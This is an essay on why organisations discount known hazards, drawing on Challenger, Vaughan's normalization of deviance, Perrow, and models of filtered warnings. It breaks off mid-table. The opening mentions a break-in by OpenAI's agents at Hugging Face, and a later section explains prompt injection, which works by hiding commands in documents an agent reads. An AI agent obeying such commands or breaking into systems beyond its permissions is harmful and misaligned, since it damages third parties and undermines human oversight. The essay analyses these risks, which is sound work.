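# How organisations building advanced technology perceive, report and discount known risks

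## What it means to discount a known hazard

A known hazard is a dangerous condition in a product or system that at least one person in the organisation has real evidence of before the organisation decides whether to go ahead. Warnings about such hazards preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 and, more recently, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sociologists, psychologists and safety engineers have studied for decades how such warnings come to be taken less seriously as they pass from the person who notices a danger to the person who could stop the launch.

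Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a condition that can lead to serious harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company builds an electric ferry, and in bench tests one battery cell in forty swells during fast charging in hot weather. The swelling cells are a hazard. The risk is the probability that a swollen cell starts a fire at sea, combined with the number of people it would kill.

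Discounting a known hazard means giving it less weight in a release decision than the available evidence warrants. A release decision is the choice to launch, ship, deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a product or system. At an AI company, it includes the choice to use a model internally before any customer sees it. A ferry company that ignores swelling battery cells has discounted the hazard even if the summer stays cool and no accident follows.

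Suppose instead that the ferry burns. Several different histories could have led to the fire. Perhaps nobody knew of the hazard, because the bench tests never included hot weather and no one had a reason to add it. Perhaps the managing director had read the full results, judged the chance of a fire small enough to accept, told the crew and the insurer, and put the reasons in writing. Or perhaps the test engineer knew, but by the time the director chose a sailing date, all that remained of her finding was a line about minor thermal anomalies.

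A fire on a passenger ship can look the same from outside whether the operator didn't know about the hazard, openly accepted it, or discounted it. Ignorance calls for better tests, while open acceptance raises the questions of whether the risk was reasonable and whether the passengers had any say in it. An operator discounts a hazard when it has the evidence but gives it too little weight. This can be hard to distinguish from open acceptance, since a director may read all the evidence and still dismiss it. What matters then is whether the weight given to the hazard matches the evidence, and outsiders can rarely judge that unless somebody wrote down the reasons at the time.

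### Four steps from finding to decision

Before a warning can affect a release decision, someone has to notice the danger, rank it against other concerns, report it to the people who decide, and get them to act differently. The ferry engineer's finding can fail at any of these steps.

An engineer may see a bulging battery cell and log it as a cosmetic defect. She has the evidence but has missed its meaning, which is close to ignorance. Or she may understand it and report a fire hazard, but the team may rank it thirty-first of forty open problems at the weekly review, below a leaking door seal, because the seal has already failed and no cell has yet caught fire. Even if the team ranks the cells first, it may leave the hot-weather results out of the director's summary, hoping to have a fix before anyone asks. Or the director may receive the whole report, thank her and commission a second study,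 but keep the sailing date and the charging rate unchanged.

Other writers divide the response to a hazard into similar stages. Harvard Business Review's *Sense and Reliability* (2003) summarises a process from Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman in which an organisation recognises a coming crisis, prioritises it and mobilises resources to stop it. *Flirting with Disaster* (2005), an essay by Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds a final duty to track each corrective action until it is complete.

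A case from American aviation shows why noticing a hazard should be distinguished from passing on a warning about it. Pilots can report dangerous incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The analysts understood the danger, but their data never reached the right people at the FAA, and the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents. The reporting system could advise the FAA but had no power to change its rules.

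### The claim that freak accidents were foreseeable

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a strong claim about how common this pattern is. People tend to regard catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Bhopal as freak accidents, they write, when closer examination shows that the hazards were well known beforehand and that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting. They sort the failures into six categories:

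- Poor risk perception. Organisations underestimate risk, for instance by multiplying together small failure probabilities for individual parts and then ignoring the tiny result.
- Incentives. Growth, profit and schedule override other concerns. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was evidence enough for the 737 MAX, and did not tell pilots about key differences.
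- Permanent rush cultures. Teams that fall behind make up the time out of safety margins.
- No bad news. Staff hide or soften findings that threaten output, especially when they have no solution to offer.
- Safe components do not imply safe systems. Every part works as specified and the combination fails.
- Kick the can. Designers push responsibility down to operators and users. After an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

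The example of "no bad news" closely fits the definition of a known hazard. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bond portfolio was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, with interest rates rising, the bank sold bonds at a loss and set off the run that destroyed it.

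The AUC in the title is the "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model performs, and the paper argues more broadly that the AI industry mistakes good scores for safety. A benchmark measures a component, but safety depends on the whole system in which people use it, including the managers, deadlines and incentives around it. More tests and documentation therefore do little if leaders ship whatever the tests show. Letting staff object is not enough either. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation needs to agree beforehand which concerns it will treat as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

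The category of safe components in unsafe systems does not really support the claim about freak accidents. When sound parts interact in a way that no designer foresaw, the hazard may be one that nobody knew about and that listening to engineers would not have revealed. A bigger worry is that all six categories come from well-known failures. These cases can establish that known hazards go unheeded in many industries, but not how often organisations receive warnings about such hazards and nothing happens. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they note that the absence of problems does not prove that a safeguard worked, even though a problem proves that it failed.

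### What a warning predicts

The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence on this subject, because governments set up inquiries into disasters, but hardly anyone sets them up for warnings that managers heeded or that turned out to be wrong.

If 100 projects each receive one serious warning and 3 end in disaster, investigators who open the files of those 3 will find a warning in every one. That finding is a poor guide to the next warning, because the other 97 projects had warnings too. A manager who has just received a warning needs to know how often warnings are followed by disaster, which in this example is 3% of the time.

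Even that figure can mislead. Suppose 60 of the teams took the warning seriously and repaired the fault, and all 3 disasters happened among the 40 that carried on regardless. The disaster rate among those 40 is 7.5%, so the repairs made the warnings look less reliable than they were. An analyst would also want to know about projects without a warning. If 900 similar projects had no warning and all went well, the warning is rather effective at identifying dangerous projects, despite its apparent false alarms, but if every project in the industry gets such a warning, it can't distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones. A small probability can still be a good reason to stop, just as most people would refuse to board a ferry with a 3% chance of burning.

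Even a complete archive would omit the warnings that people were unwilling to give. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn of unlikely, large-scale risks. They expected that, if nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources.

The most direct remedy is to log dangerous events regardless of their outcome. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) argues for doing this with precursors, the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. Precursors are far more common than accidents, and with enough of them analysts can estimate the probability of an accident given a particular precursor, which the inquiry into 3 disasters could not provide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs such a programme.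 Plant operators must report certain events, and the commission's analysts assess how severe each one was, even though none led to a meltdown.

Registers have problems of their own. If the threshold for a report is too high, operators leave out dangers that nobody anticipated, and if it is too low, false alarms overwhelm the analysts and staff stop trusting the system. The number of reports is also an unreliable measure of danger. According to Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, reports to the aviation system grew tenfold between 1983 and 1991, while accident rates stayed roughly constant. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who files a report gains limited immunity from FAA penalties, so the count depends on who chooses to report.

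Experiments offer another way around the problem, because a researcher can give the same warning to many groups and count every response, including those from groups for which nothing would have gone wrong. But experiments are less realistic, since the participants have no careers or launch dates at stake.

### How a known ending changes an old warning

Even someone with a complete set of files reads them knowing what happened next. Leveson, in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, argues that warning signs always precede a major accident, but that people often perceive them only as noise beforehand. Knowing the outcome can produce hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define as seeing an event, once it has happened, as easier to predict than it really was.

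The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one, and for most of them that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Students who were told no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, across several events and groups, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

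The students in the same experiment also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, although the fact and everything before it were worded identically for both groups. An engineer's memo can likewise seem more relevant to readers who know that the spacecraft was lost. The effect is probably stronger for such a memo than for most documents, because the students' odds shifted most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

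Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, in fields from medical diagnosis to auditing. The tendency seems real, but the 10.8-point figure is not a fixed correction to apply to an inquiry's conclusions.

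Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. *Investigators are human too* (2025), a study of people who investigate patient-safety incidents, found that they assigned staff more responsibility when the outcome was worse. Severity did not clearly affect how avoidable they thought the incidents were. They rated nearly all of them as avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, which may itself be an effect of hindsight.

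It is still reasonable to learn from accidents. Roese and Vohs point out that knowing an outcome helps people decide what to do now and plan for the future, but leads to errors when they use it to judge someone who could not have known it. The ferry company should change its batteries after a fire whether or not anyone was at fault.

The best protection against hindsight bias when judging past decisions is a judgment recorded before the outcome, such as a dated test report or a written forecast. Testimony after the event is weaker, since people misremember their own earlier predictions. Researchers can also vary the ending of a case. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case ending in a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident, to compare how they reviewed the earlier care. Investigators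 who have only the actual outcome can consider how events might have gone otherwise. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it can backfire if they try to think of more than two or three alternatives.

An investigator who picks one warning memo out of thousands already knows how the project turned out, even though the engineer who wrote it did not. To find out whether the memo stood out at the time, someone would have to count how many memos from the same stage of projects that went well sound just as alarming.

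## Theories from the study of disasters

Counting the memos in old files could show whether a warning stood out at the time, but not why the people who read it carried on. Sociologists and engineers have proposed several explanations, most drawn from the records of disasters. A theory built this way will fit the disasters it came from. A theory that would fit any other disaster just as well explains little, so each one needs some observation that would count against it.

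### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, argued that disasters take years to develop. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three major disasters, and he expanded the work in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). In his account, an organisation begins with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions to match. Then, during what Turner called the incubation period, events occur that contradict those beliefs, and people miss or misread them. The period ends when a further incident exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure. By then so many faults have built up that the nature of the last mistake hardly matters.

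*Barry Turner*, a 2023 review of his work, gives Turner's reasons why such events pile up unnoticed. Information gets lost in complex situations, precautions go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. People can also fix their attention on a "decoy", a problem that obscures a bigger one. Staff disregard complaints from outsiders. Turner observed that powerful groups specify which hazards they recognise, so an outsider with a complaint may be disputing the official definition of danger.

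In *Theorizing disaster*, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts how a NASA manager described something very like a decoy to her. The manager was responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets and spent far more time on their parachutes than on the eroding rubber seals in their joints, whose failure later destroyed Challenger. A booster with a failed parachute sank, which was expensive, while the erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences".

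Turner limited the incubation period to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the only failure was a poor response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to call the result an accident than a disaster. His theory therefore helps explain why a ferry engineer might log a swollen battery cell as a cosmetic defect, but not why a director who had read the full report would let the ferry sail anyway.

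Turner's theory predicts that investigators will find years of contradictory events before a disaster. This prediction is too easy to satisfy, because any large organisation has out-of-date rules and complaints it has ignored, and, as the sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out, inquiries look only at failures. If auditors found just as many decoys and dismissed complaints in companies that never had a disaster, Turner would have described organisations in general rather than how disasters develop.

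### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find misconduct. After about a year, she examined three of the most controversial actions that the official inquiry had identified as rule violations, and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages.

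She found a sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch, and called it the normalization of deviance:

1. Engineers inspect the boosters after a flight, find damage that the design did not predict, and treat it as a sign of potential danger.
2. They analyse the damage and calculate how much of it the joint can tolerate.
3. They formally reclassify the damage as an "acceptable risk", within a numerical limit.
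4. The next flight returns safely, and the limit becomes a precedent. Engineers now compare new damage with the limit instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage at all.

The engineers in this sequence take the problem seriously and analyse it at each step, but over the years they accept more and more erosion. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the damage caused so little alarm. Sometimes several clean flights followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Sometimes the damage came from circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like the machine's normal behaviour.

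Vaughan's second concept, the culture of production, explains why the sequence continued. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA's leaders accelerated the launch schedule to secure future funding. Managers and engineers had learned from their profession to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. One chief engineer told Vaughan that a redesign needed a strong reason, which meant that anyone who wanted to stop flights had to show that the shuttle was unsafe to fly.

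Structural secrecy, her third concept, explains why senior officials did not intervene. People within the agency knew about the erosion, but the reports that reached senior officials did not convey how serious it was. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the case was presented in two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data. Outside safety panels depended on the project's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

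The theory makes two testable predictions. The first is that an organisation will stop for an unmistakable danger but carry on with an ambiguous one, and NASA did halt flights to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The second is that the pattern will return if its causes remain. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept it much as they had accepted the erosion. This is good evidence for Vaughan's theory, but it is not an independent test because she worked for the board that investigated Columbia.

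Her account would be wrong if engineers had privately called the seals unsafe while signing charts that listed them as acceptable, or if the limit on acceptable damage had never changed.

### Whether managers knowingly gamble

The presidential commission that investigated Challenger gave the impression that managers had knowingly taken a chance to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this explanation the theory of the amorally calculating manager. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. He said NASA accepted the erosion because the previous flight had survived it.

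Vaughan replies that the commission misunderstood NASA's language. Feynman was astonished to read "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters, but NASA's procedures required those words on the charts for every shuttle component. An engineer's warning of "catastrophe" used an official category that covered more than 700 other parts. Her best evidence is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier charts that called the seals acceptable. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the night before the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed it, which hid the engineers' earlier agreement that the seals were acceptable.

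In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) argues that "mistake" is the wrong word for a series of choices. NASA picked the booster design that ranked lowest of four on engineering grounds. Senior officials cut safety staff and testing, and nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. Vaughan herself wrote that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system", and Allinson insists that she can't also call the disaster a mistake.

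Much of this contradiction disappears if officials and engineers are considered separately. Officials far from the engineering work could have knowingly traded safety for money, while the engineers below them sincerely misjudged the seals. But a sincere judgment can still be unreasonable. Allinson repeats Feynman's example of a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has failed, because its designers intended no crack at all, and the uncracked two-thirds does not give it a safety factor of three. The engineers who treated partial erosion of the seals as a safety margin were likewise discounting the hazard.

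Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most forcefully to the launch, had a different complaint about Vaughan's manuscript: "You make us sound like puppets." If shared beliefs explain why everyone else went along, the theory still has to explain why he resisted. Vaughan reports that no other participant who read the draft disputed her interpretation. This is weak support for her interpretation, because people involved in a fatal decision have good reason to prefer an account in which they were sincere.

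### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

An organisation can also get into danger without anyone gambling or reinterpreting a warning. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that managers push work towards efficiency while workers look for ways to save effort. Together, these pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, while safety campaigns push in the opposite direction.

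Rasmussen applied the model to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made the decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, its passengers, the ports and the timetable, and each tried to save money or time in their own area. The results included extra weight, too many passengers, a changed docking procedure and pressure to leave quickly, and none of the decision makers could see how these would combine. In such a case, a director may have no single warning to discount, because each department knows only part of the hazard.

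On this view, organisations tend to use up their safety gains. Rasmussen reports that when his colleagues improved the safety of one part of a system, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the benefit. It would count against this view if a company under heavy cost pressure stayed the same distance from a known safety limit for years with nothing counteracting that pressure. The limit has to be measured independently, for instance from a ship's stability calculations, because an analyst who locates it only after an accident will always find that the organisation drifted across it.

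### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Perrow doubted that even a well-run organisation could prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he identified two properties that make a system dangerous. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot follow. It is tightly coupled when a failure spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Adding backup devices may increase the danger, because they make the system more complex.

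An accident of this kind involves no known hazard to discount. But Perrow later wrote that only a few disasters would be such "system accidents" and that the vast majority would have organisational and cultural causes. According to Allinson, Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident.

High-reliability researchers are more optimistic. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later developed the theory, arguing that these organisations look for small failures, resist simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and let the people who know most make decisions in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. A small failure therefore gets attention before it can combine with others.

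*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both sides. Perrow's theory predicts trouble in aviation and nuclear weapons, they write, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Oil refineries and mines, which he rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have poor records. This comparison is not quite fair to Perrow, since a mine can have many ordinary accidents without having any system accidents. A more serious problem, which Perrow admitted, is that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. To test the theory, researchers would have to rate systems from their designs without knowing their safety records. If the ratings failed to predict system accidents, his theory would be wrong.

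High-reliability theory has the opposite weakness, because its supporters chose organisations with good records. Organisations with bad records might have the same habits. The carriers also had unusual advantages. The researchers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and their technology had changed slowly over decades. A company racing to release a new product has neither advantage. The theory would be wrong if organisations with these habits had as many accidents as others doing similarly dangerous work with similar technology.

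Leveson and colleagues argue that the two camps were often discussing different systems. Backups protect against random failures of individual parts, but not against a flawed design. Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system's parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. So whether Perrow's argument applies to a system depends partly on how engineers design it, long before anyone has to respond to a warning.

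Many managers try to prevent accidents by installing a "safety culture". In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the American sociologist Susan Silbey argued that such programmes tend to reduce culture to the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority, and overlook conflicts of interest and inequalities of power. She held that culture emerges from how people live and work together, so managers cannot engineer it as a tool against accidents. Reason (1997) describes the underlying disagreement as whether culture is something an organisation "has" or something it "is".

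NASA's experience supports Silbey's criticism. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety teams were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Before the later Columbia accident, NASA's managers said that safety came first, while shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station. Silbey's criticism would be weaker if a programme aimed only at attitudes reduced accidents while budgets and authority stayed the same.

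### Normalization of deviance in AI products

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to the growing over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents, which can take actions such as running code. These models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, for example by hiding commands in a document that the model reads. Rehberger argues that companies let untrusted output trigger consequential actions and then drop human checks because "it worked last time", confusing the absence of a successful attack with security.

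As NASA did in Vaughan's account, companies treat a run of successes as evidence of safety. A clean record may be even weaker evidence for AI agents than it was for the shuttle, because attackers may wait until agents control something worth stealing, whereas the forces on the shuttle's rubber seals did not depend on whether anyone would profit if they failed.

Other parts fit less well. Willison explains normalization of deviance as getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but Vaughan found that NASA's staff had followed their rules. The shuttle's designers expected no erosion, so any damage departed from a clear standard. Language models have always been unreliable, and companies depart instead from a general security principle against trusting untrusted output. It is also unclear whether the companies have come to believe that their products are safe. According to daily.dev's summary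 of the essay, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge weaknesses such as prompt injection but release vulnerable products under competitive pressure. That looks more like the deliberate gamble that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger, or like open acceptance of a risk.

Vaughan's definition depends on how people inside an organisation reach their decisions, so a product's behaviour alone cannot show whether the case fits it. The case would fit closely if a company's records showed that it had required human approval for an agent's actions, investigated an unexpected failure, declared failures of that kind acceptable, and then relaxed the requirement after months without an attack.

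## Mathematical models of filtered warnings and shared denial

Vaughan argued that competent engineers who followed their rules could still misjudge a danger together. Economists have reached similar conclusions with small mathematical models, in which each person acts sensibly given what they know and what they stand to gain, but the organisation gives a hazard too little weight. These models are useful because their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can calculate how much discounting follows from five layers of management, or from a small difference in caution between an engineer and her director. They can't establish that any real company works this way.

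### Warnings lost on the way up

Suppose five people stand between the ferry engineer and the managing director, and each passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8. The director then hears about the swelling battery cells with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if each person passed on 95% of serious warnings, almost a quarter would not reach the director.

A warning can also reach the director in a weaker form. If the engineer puts the chance of a fire at 10%, and each of the five people who pass the estimate on lowers it by 30%, perhaps because the bench tests seemed harsh, the director sees an estimate of about 1.7%.

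The economist Gordon Tullock, who had worked for the US State Department for nine years, described such losses in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), calling the process "whispering down the lane". Econlib, an economics website, quotes him as saying that error increases exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

Random error alone would not produce discounting, because garbled messages should exaggerate a danger about as often as they play it down. Downs gives a reason for the errors to lean one way in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which summarises the theory he later published in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, and their superiors decide on their promotions, so they distort what they send upwards. Under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level, and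 the people at the top may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. But Downs also describes "zealots", who are loyal to a narrow cause, and a zealot for battery safety might well exaggerate a warning, turning 10% into 20%.

Downs wrote about organisations that do not sell their output in a market, which excludes most companies. But he accepted that a department within a company can qualify if its output has no market price. A safety team fits this description fairly well, since customers do not pay separately for accident prevention.

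A director who knew how much each level had lowered the estimate could recover the original 10% by dividing 1.7% by 0.168, but he rarely knows. A report of 1.7% might be a lowered 10% or an estimate that was 1.7% from the start. Silence is just as hard to interpret. If one ferry in ten has a serious battery fault, and warnings get through 33% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the director's estimate only from 10% to about 7%, but a director who assumes that his staff would have told him will put it near zero.

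Downs recommends building overlapping channels and letting information bypass the middle of the hierarchy. In the ferry example, a second chain of five people raises the chance that the warning arrives from 33% to 55%, while a bypass that leaves two people in between raises it to 64%. The 55% figure assumes that the two chains fail independently. If both depend on the same programme for their budgets, as NASA's local safety teams did, they may drop the same warnings, and the second chain adds little. Downs admits such arrangements look inefficient, and one of his "laws" is that an attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

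The least realistic assumption is that staff drop every warning at the same rate. A director can't read everything, so staff are supposed to filter. If they filter well, most of the warnings they drop are trivial, and a low overall pass rate is no cause for concern.

### Why a sincere alarm gets a muted response

Removing the middle managers does not solve the problem if the director doubts what the engineer tells him. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a conversation between someone who knows the facts and someone who makes the decision, when the two want slightly different things. Talk in their model is "cheap", meaning that the speaker loses nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot check it.

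Let the danger from the batteries be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The director chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal the danger. The engineer is more cautious and wants the level to equal the danger plus a fixed amount b, which both of them know. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level they wanted.

If b = 0.1 and the director believed whatever number he heard, an engineer who found a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the precaution she prefers. The director would learn to subtract 0.1, so the engineer would add 0.2, and so on. No exact report can therefore be credible. A vaguer message, such as "low" or "high", can be, because exaggerating then means jumping a whole category, which may lead the director to take more precaution than the engineer wants.

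The boundary between the categories has to fall where the engineer is indifferent between the two messages. Suppose it is at 0.3. If the director hears "low", he knows only that the danger is between 0 and 0.3, so he chooses the midpoint, 0.15. If he hears "high", he chooses 0.65. An engineer who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a precaution of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. She prefers to say "low" when the danger is below the boundary and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to lie.

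With more than two messages, the same reasoning makes each category 4b longer than the one below it. Wolitzky (2024) derives this condition for this version of the model in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course. If there are N categories and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Because L must be positive, the largest possible number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. That number is seven for b = 0.01, three for b = 0.05 and two for b = 0.1, where N = 3 would give 1.2. When b is 0.25 or more, only one category remains, and the director takes a precaution of 0.5 whatever the engineer tells him.

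Now suppose that, at b = 0.1, the engineer finds a danger of 0.9. She truthfully reports "high", and the director responds with 0.65. That is the average danger when she reports "high", because she uses the same word for a danger of 0.35, so he isn't being careless or wishful. But the company has still discounted the hazard, because it has evidence of a danger of 0.9 and acts as if it were 0.65. A cautious engineer's "low" is more precise than her "high", since it narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale.

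The engineer also loses from this. Her average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to reporting exact figures. The director's average loss is 0.031, but it would fall to 0.01 if he let her choose the precaution. He therefore does better to hand over the decision than to ask for her advice and decide himself. Letting the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier abort a landing avoids the problem in the same way.

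The director's response depends on how cautious he believes the engineer is. If he mistakes a neutral engineer for a cautious one, he will discount her alarms just as much. If he thinks she would try to stop the sailing whatever the tests showed, nothing she says can inform him. There is also always an equilibrium, a pattern in which neither person can do better by changing only their own behaviour, where the engineer's messages carry no information and the director ignores them. A company can get stuck in this equilibrium even when b is small.

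The result changes if the informed person can prove that the true value is at least as high as it is. Full disclosure is then the only outcome, according to Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007). An engineer with the worst possible finding will prove it so that the director doesn't mistake it for a milder one. The engineer with the next worst finding then has the same reason to prove hers, and so on down the scale, until the director can take silence to mean that there is no danger. But proof is hardest to produce for rare hazards such as a ferry fire, where the engineer may have only a swollen cell to show the director.

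A second adviser can also help. Wolitzky explains how two advisers may both tell the truth if the director responds to any disagreement between them with a decision both dislike, though he notes that the simplest version of this arrangement is not necessarily realistic. Overlapping channels can therefore discourage exaggeration as well as replace lost warnings.

The model's central theorem is correct, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The model's simple setting is a more important limitation. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studied decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and found an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly what she would have chosen with full authority. Since new technology is usually complex, its engineers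 may have more influence than the two-message example suggests. People are also more honest than the model assumes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of laboratory experiments, reports persistent "over-communication", in which players reveal more than the theory predicts.

### Pay that rewards agreement

The engineer in Crawford and Sobel's model cares only about how much precaution the company takes. Real engineers also care about pay and promotion, which often depend on a superior's opinion of their work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that this dependence gives them a reason to agree with the superior, even when the company would prefer the truth.

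The company can't see how hard the engineer worked on her estimate, but her supervisor has a rough impression of the risk. Careful testing tends to bring her estimate closer to the truth, and so, on average, closer to that of any supervisor who is roughly right. The company can therefore reward effort by rewarding agreement with the supervisor. But if she can guess what he thinks, she can get the reward by reporting that instead of what she found.

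Suppose, for example, that she earns a bonus of $10,000, minus $1,000 for each percentage point between her estimate and her supervisor's. Her tests point to a 10% risk, and she has heard him say 2%. An honest report earns her $2,000, while repeating his figure earns her the full $10,000. If she repeats it, the supervisor has two estimates of 2% and may feel twice as confident, although her estimate only copies his. If each manager in a chain does the same, the director's first impression is passed down the hierarchy and reported back up as a finding. This is one way to get the result that Downs described, in which reports to the people at the top reflect what they already believe.

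If the company abolished the bonus, the engineer would have no reason to hide the 10%, but less reason to spend weeks on hot-weather tests. Prendergast finds that a company may be right to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. He also finds that the pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed "integrity contract" can get both effort and truthful reports. So the problem may lie in how companies usually judge performance rather than in performance pay itself. But a supervisor who thinks more highly of people who agree with him creates the same incentive without a formal bonus, and then there is no contract to redesign.

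### When denial spreads

In the models described so far, someone does not receive the truth. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines the case in which everyone receives the same bad news at once. Each person can accept the news or, with little or no effort, put it out of mind. People put it out of mind because hope feels better than dread, and their well-being depends on how they feel while waiting for an outcome as well as on the outcome itself.

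Imagine a team that may be working on a good project or a bad one. Each member's payoff is the value of the project multiplied by the work put into it, with half the weight on their own work and half on their colleagues'. If everyone works, a good project is worth 1 to each of them and a bad one −2. Working costs 0.2. Before any news, the chance that the project is good is 90%. A period of hope or dread counts as much as the result that follows. Then the news arrives, and it is bad. People who accept it stop working, and people who deny it carry on. Bénabou's equations give each member these scores:

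| | You accept the news | You deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| **Your colleagues accept it** | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Your colleagues deny it** | −2 | −1.5 |

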